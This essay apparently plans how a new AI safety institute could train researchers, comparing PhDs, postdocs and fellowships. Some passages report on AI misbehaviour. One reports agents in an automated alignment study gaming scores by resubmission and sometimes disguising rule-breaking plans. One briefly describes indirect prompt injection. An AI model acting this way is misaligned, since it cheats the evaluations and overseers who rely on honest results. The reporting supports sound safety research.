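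One hour a week is a low estimate because it leaves out reading drafts and choosing people. It probably understates the time needed for the fellowship most, since each PI would have to pick four new fellows a year, compared with about one PhD student. In summer 2026, MATS gave about four people a work test or interview for every offer it made, so 80 fellows might mean more than 300 tests and interviews a year. Beginners may also need more help. If fellows got two hours a week, which some MATS mentors already give, 40 of them would take as much of the PIs' time as 80 PhD students at one hour each.

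### Eighteen PhDs or 80 alumni

The 18 PhD graduates would have done about 80 years of research at the institute in total, compared with only 40 years for the 80 fellowship alumni, although the fellowship looks far more productive in the table. The PhD graduates would also have had much more practice in choosing their own questions.

Safety organisations say they are short of people who can lead research. Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the alternatives to a PhD are usually much worse at producing research leads. Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety need a PhD, though. Someone who wants to become very good at experiments would do better to join a strong team as a research engineer.

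If the aim is to produce research leads, the formula allows a rough comparison. A PhD student stays nine times as long as a fellow, so the same amount of a PI's time produces nine times as many fellowship alumni as PhD graduates. The PhD is therefore the better use of that time only if a graduate is more than nine times as likely as a fellow to become a research lead. Nobody seems to have measured this. The comparison would also depend on what the fellows did next, because a fellow who went on to a PhD elsewhere might become a research lead partly because of the fellowship and partly because of the PhD.

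The institute could bring a physicist or a mathematician into AI safety, or give a new PhD graduate the experience needed to run a group. But the 12 postdocs wouldn't add 12 people with doctorates to the field.

The routes also produce their first researchers at very different times. University admissions follow a fixed calendar, and *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that even a prompt applicant waits almost a year to start. An institute that signed an agreement with a university in spring 2027 could recruit students who applied that December. They would start in autumn 2028, move to the institute a year later and finish in about early 2034. The first fellows could finish before those students enrolled. Joint appointments would be quicker if the institute hired professors who already had students.

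### Is a PhD too slow?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, a system that could work on both AI development and safety under human supervision. Someone who applied for a PhD in December 2026 would still be in the first year then. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who recently resigned from Anthropic, has called the next year or two "crunch time". If he is right, a PhD that starts now will finish too late to matter much. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* concludes that people who mainly want skills or credibility should consider going straight into a job.

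A common argument for the PhD is that students spend most of their time doing research, so those years aren't lost if the research is about safety. The strength of this argument depends on how much time is left. Suppose someone has ten years to contribute before AI systems take over the work, and a PhD takes five of them. If the thesis research were useless, the PhD would have to double the value of the remaining five years. If it were half as useful as a job, a 50% increase would be enough. With 20 years left and the same half-useful thesis, the increase needed falls to about 17%. With only five years left, the PhD makes sense only if the thesis is at least as useful as the job.

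There are reasons to expect slower progress than a company's target implies. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Computing power may also become a tighter limit, and politics could slow progress too. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. If AI systems take decades to match human researchers, as slower forecasts predict, today's students would have most of a career after the PhD.

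An institute can plan for both slow and fast AI progress by keeping some PhD places in case progress is slow, while most of its people do work that would be useful if it is fast. It should also prefer universities that let students begin safety research early, because students who spend their first two years on something else lose the most if progress is fast. Students who change their minds can leave early, though probably without the degree.

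### Public theses and private findings

A PhD student has to write a thesis that other people can read, but a safety researcher may discover something dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get a model to help with a weapon. A student whose main result has to stay secret may not be able to graduate.

This is a problem for a few projects, but probably not for most of the field. Security researchers often publish attacks so that others can defend against them. Abdelnabi, in *Work with Sahar Abdelnabi*, credits the group's earlier work with discovering indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. The discovery made more attackers aware of the weakness, but developers also needed to know about it before they could fix it.

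The institute can give the most sensitive projects to staff, much as Janelia gives its large team projects to career scientists, but students would then miss some of the most important work. A fellow or postdoc could work on these projects, but would then have less to show a future employer. The supervisor and student should agree on a publishable topic at the start, because finding a new one in the fourth year is much harder.

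### Pay at the AI companies

AI companies can pay researchers much more than universities or most nonprofits can. The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety pays $80,000 a year, plus $10,000 for research expenses, according to the University at Albany. The number of possible employers is also growing. Singh reports that investors put $23 billion into 29 new private AI laboratories over two years.

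The Future of Life Institute has tried to make company jobs less attractive to the Buterin fellows it funds. Fellows promise to give half their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, to charity if they join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic within two years of finishing. This removes much of the financial reason to go, but it may also put off good applicants who want to work on safety inside those companies. An institute would need to decide whether it objects to such jobs before copying the rule.

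An institute could also pay more. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder Coefficient Giving encourages organisations to consider higher salaries and larger computing budgets. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that Resolution pays more than nonprofits and universities usually do, but less than the leading companies offer once shares are included.

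Higher pay would help an institute keep staff and postdocs more than it would help recruit PhD students. People who start a PhD have already accepted several years of low pay, and the institute gets their research even if they later join a company. It is harder to persuade someone with a good job offer to start a PhD. The institute could add to the stipend if the university allowed it, but it would have to add a great deal to match a company's salary.

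### Models and computing

A safety institute needs access to good AI models and to computers for running experiments. By August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. An institute would have to pay those prices, so the same use over 230 working days would cost about $138,000 a person, or $11 million a year for 80 PhD students. That is more than the students would cost at Stanford's 2026–27 rates.

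No institute of this size could train its own leading model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* puts the cost of training GPT-4, now an old model, at up to $200 million, which is more than Resolution's whole grant. But a lot of useful research costs much less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran most of their experiments on freely available models with two to seven billion parameters, training each for about half an hour on one processor, which a university laboratory could also do.

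One of the paper's experiments would have been much harder to run outside a company because it used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its safety training. The first author was in the Anthropic Fellows Program. A fellowship inside a company can offer better access to such models than a PhD at an independent institute, though a PhD student could get similar access through an internship.

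An institute might also persuade companies to provide access. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised £100 million in credits to a new independent biosecurity laboratory in Britain, according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. A safety institute might hesitate to depend on companies whose products it wants to criticise. Students would be especially vulnerable, because they could be unable to run their experiments if a company withdrew its credits halfway through a thesis.

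### What the degree is worth

*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues that employers in machine learning and AI safety care about good work, not degrees. This is probably true of many research engineering jobs. A fellow with an impressive paper and a strong reference may have little to gain from five more years at a university.

But some of the jobs alumni might take next require a doctorate. Postdocs are one example, and *Fellow in Residence, AI Institute* advertises a 12–18 month position at Schmidt Sciences that is open only to recent PhD graduates. Universities also normally expect professors to have a PhD. If an institute trained people only through fellowships, few of its alumni could later supervise PhD students unless they got the degree elsewhere.

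The degree also protects trainees against changes in the field. If funders lose interest in AI safety, a computer science PhD will still be useful in other work, while employers outside the field may not recognise a new fellowship. This protection benefits the trainee much more than the institute, which may be why institutes can easily undervalue it.

Some people who could start a PhD have no good job to take instead. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* notes that many people who have just finished a programme like MATS have no firm plans, and argues that a PhD is often better than independent research. A PhD student at least has a supervisor and several years of income.

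### Influence on universities

An institute whose scientists are also professors can change what a university teaches. These scientists can give lectures, sit on committees and supervise students who would otherwise have chosen another subject. If those students become professors themselves, they can train more people. A standalone fellowship has little of this effect.

The institute adds most when a department appoints someone new. If the institute hires professors who were already supervising safety research on campus, their students might get better facilities, but the university would have no more safety supervisors than before.

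Funders can also influence universities without an institute. The UK AI Security Institute has chosen the first 60 recipients of grants from its Alignment Project, which now has £27 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes students who stay at their own universities. IEAI's *Launch of the alignAI Project Website* describes a European network that will train 17 doctoral students and whose members include several universities and a research institute, Idiap. Grants like these are faster to arrange than professorships and can reach many departments, but they eventually run out, while a professor may stay for decades.

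### If AI systems do the routine research

Junior researchers usually learn by doing the work that senior researchers no longer have time for. They write code, run experiments and work out why some results don't make sense. AI systems now do more and more of this work.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every workday by a human in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work people hand over to the agents, not how many people the agents could replace.

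OpenAI's figures warrant some caution because the company is measuring its own product. It calls the measurements preliminary, and its definition of a researcher includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Another AI system judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

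Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a typical safety fellowship project. They asked agents to fix ten known faults in AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to prompts designed to get round safety training. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to train the fault out of a small model, wrote the code and saw how the model scored on public tests. They had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on a further test the agents had not seen.

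The researchers then asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for one of the same faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults these people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

The comparison is unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could use their scores to improve their work, while the people had one attempt and no results to learn from. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck helped. Researchers at a leading company with more time might have done better.

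Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one person's eight-hour day, though this excludes the cost of the processors used to train models. Biology laboratories take PhD students partly because they need the labour. If agents come to do routine safety research this cheaply, a PI will have much less reason to take a beginner, and an institute will have to treat training as an expense.

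### What would be left to learn?

Chen and colleagues' agents could improve a score, but people had chosen the faults and the tests. The method is of little use when a fault is new and nobody has a test for it. Finding such faults may therefore be a better project for a beginner than fixing known ones. Anthropic describes fellows who studied whether a model could pass on a preference through apparently unrelated data. A model with a preference for owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect appeared only when both came from the same base model.

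Someone also has to check the agents' work. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then release a dangerous system while believing they had made it safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of research.

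People learn to recognise a broken experiment partly by breaking a few themselves, and an AI agent that fixes every bug takes away that practice. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the sessions where colleagues help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This probably saves time, but a beginner's question about a bug can also lead to a conversation about whether the experiment was worth running.

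On the other hand, agents could let beginners practise judgement much sooner. High-level planning still makes up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produce, so a junior researcher who uses them has to decide from the first week what to try. A fellow who could finish three small projects in the time one used to take would see more of their guesses succeed or fail. Employers told MATS that this kind of judgement is the hardest skill to teach. There is no good evidence yet on whether people learn more or less this way.

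An institute could deliberately keep some of the old practice by asking every trainee to run one experiment without agents and explain each step. It could also use agents' mistakes as exercises. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In a few, an agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. A supervisor could give trainees a mixture of honest and dishonest records and see how many they sorted correctly.

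Automation probably weakens the case for short fellowships in which a mentor assigns a ready-made project, since an AI agent may soon do the project more cheaply. A PhD leaves more time to develop judgement, but it also requires predicting further ahead which skills people will need. If the fastest forecasts of automation are right, neither will help much, and the institute would do better to hire people who can already lead research.

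### What new institutes plan

Several independent AI safety organisations have started recently, and others have proposed larger ones. The plans for these organisations focus more on senior researchers and computing than on training researchers.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that wants to develop AI safety guarantees similar to those in cryptography. It plans working groups and an active visitor programme, and its researchers will use AI agents to suggest ideas and check proofs. RESI wants people to share ideas early instead of competing to publish first. That could hurt a student who needs original results for a thesis, but RESI promises to help junior researchers get credit and build careers. It hasn't yet chosen the leaders of its working groups, so it is too early to know how it will carry out that promise.

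According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. Resolution will pass a small part of the money on to outside researchers. A funder could set similar conditions on money for training, for example by releasing money for PhD places once a university had agreed to admit the students.

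LawZero in Montreal has C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It will use the money for staff, its own computing and an office in Berlin. LawZero began inside Mila, and many of its researchers have ties there. These ties may give it better access to students than an institute that starts with no university contacts would have.

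The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes a much smaller institute, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. It would follow the example of the Institute for Advanced Study and would not need access to companies' private AI models. Eighty PhD students at Stanford's prices would use up more than half of that budget, so such an institute could afford only a handful of trainees.

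At the other extreme, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* suggests hiring hundreds or thousands of researchers and engineers, including some attracted from AI companies by competitive pay. An institute this large could hardly train its own staff. At 18 PhDs a year, the 20-group institute would take more than 50 years to train a thousand researchers.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage thinks the main obstacle to a "CERN for AI", an international AI laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, is that nobody has written a detailed plan. The section on training would be one of the easier parts to write, because biology institutes have already tried most of the options.

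The closest working example may be the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany, where Maksym Andriushchenko leads a group on AI safety and alignment. Its newer group leaders, including Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi, are also affiliated with a local Max Planck institute. Abdelnabi has advertised for PhD students and research interns. According to Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows*, the institute has a €100 million endowment and planned to recruit up to 15 principal investigators.

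This kind of endowment makes it easier to promise a student several years of support. Project grants are often shorter. For example, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* announced UK government funding for five researchers, but only for two years.

### A possible order

A new institute should hire experienced researchers first, because every other way of training researchers needs supervisors. It can recruit postdocs at the same time, without a partner university. *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* advertises a two-year postdoc in mathematics for AI safety at the Fields Institute, so this route is also open to more theoretical research. Computer scientists may prefer a staff job or, if senior researchers have time to advise them, a small independent group.

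A standalone institute could take its first fellows from an existing programme, as LawZero has done through MATS. It would not have to run admissions, and its PIs could find out whether they like supervising beginners. If they do, the institute could start its own fellowship in the second or third year, provided there are jobs or PhD places for the fellows afterwards. Forty places would be too many for an institute that could hire only two or three of the fellows.

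Fellows may also need some teaching. Iliad plans to run a four-week introduction to technical alignment during the first month of its three-month research fellowship, and fellows can drop in on the lectures. An institute could do something similar without offering a year of graduate courses.

The institute should begin talks with a university straight away, even though this route will take the longest to produce researchers. Joint appointments are the best choice if there is a good university nearby and the institute's PIs fit its departments. They should be easier to arrange for PIs who work on machine learning or mathematics than for those who combine AI with policy. The institute could start with PIs who are already professors and give each of them one student.

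If departments won't appoint the institute's scientists but will share students, a joint graduate programme is the next best option. It also suits a remote institute, provided students get to know the institute early, but the number of students would probably stay small.

An in-house graduate school should be the last option, if it is tried at all. It makes sense for a large institute that has secure funding and enough subjects to teach but no university willing to work with it. Stowers took nine years to get from its first class to accreditation. That is far too long if advanced AI is forecast to arrive soon, and if it is forecast to arrive later, the institute has time to try the other routes first.

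Before it takes any PhD students, the institute should promise to support them until they finish, even if it changes direction. Rubin and O'Shea planned in 2019 to give each of Janelia's new research areas 15 years. But in June 2026, McMurray reported in *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* that Janelia was ending its rodent research and giving the affected laboratories three years to close. A PhD student who had just arrived would need longer than that to finish. AI safety changes faster than neuroscience, so students there would need the promise even more.

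After several years, the 20 groups might each have one PhD student, one postdoc and one fellow at a time. On the same assumptions as before, about four people would finish a PhD each year, five would leave after a postdoc and 40 would complete a fellowship. Each PI would spend about three hours a week on individual meetings. The institute could change the number of fellowship places every six months as AI systems improved, but it would have to plan its PhD places about five years ahead.
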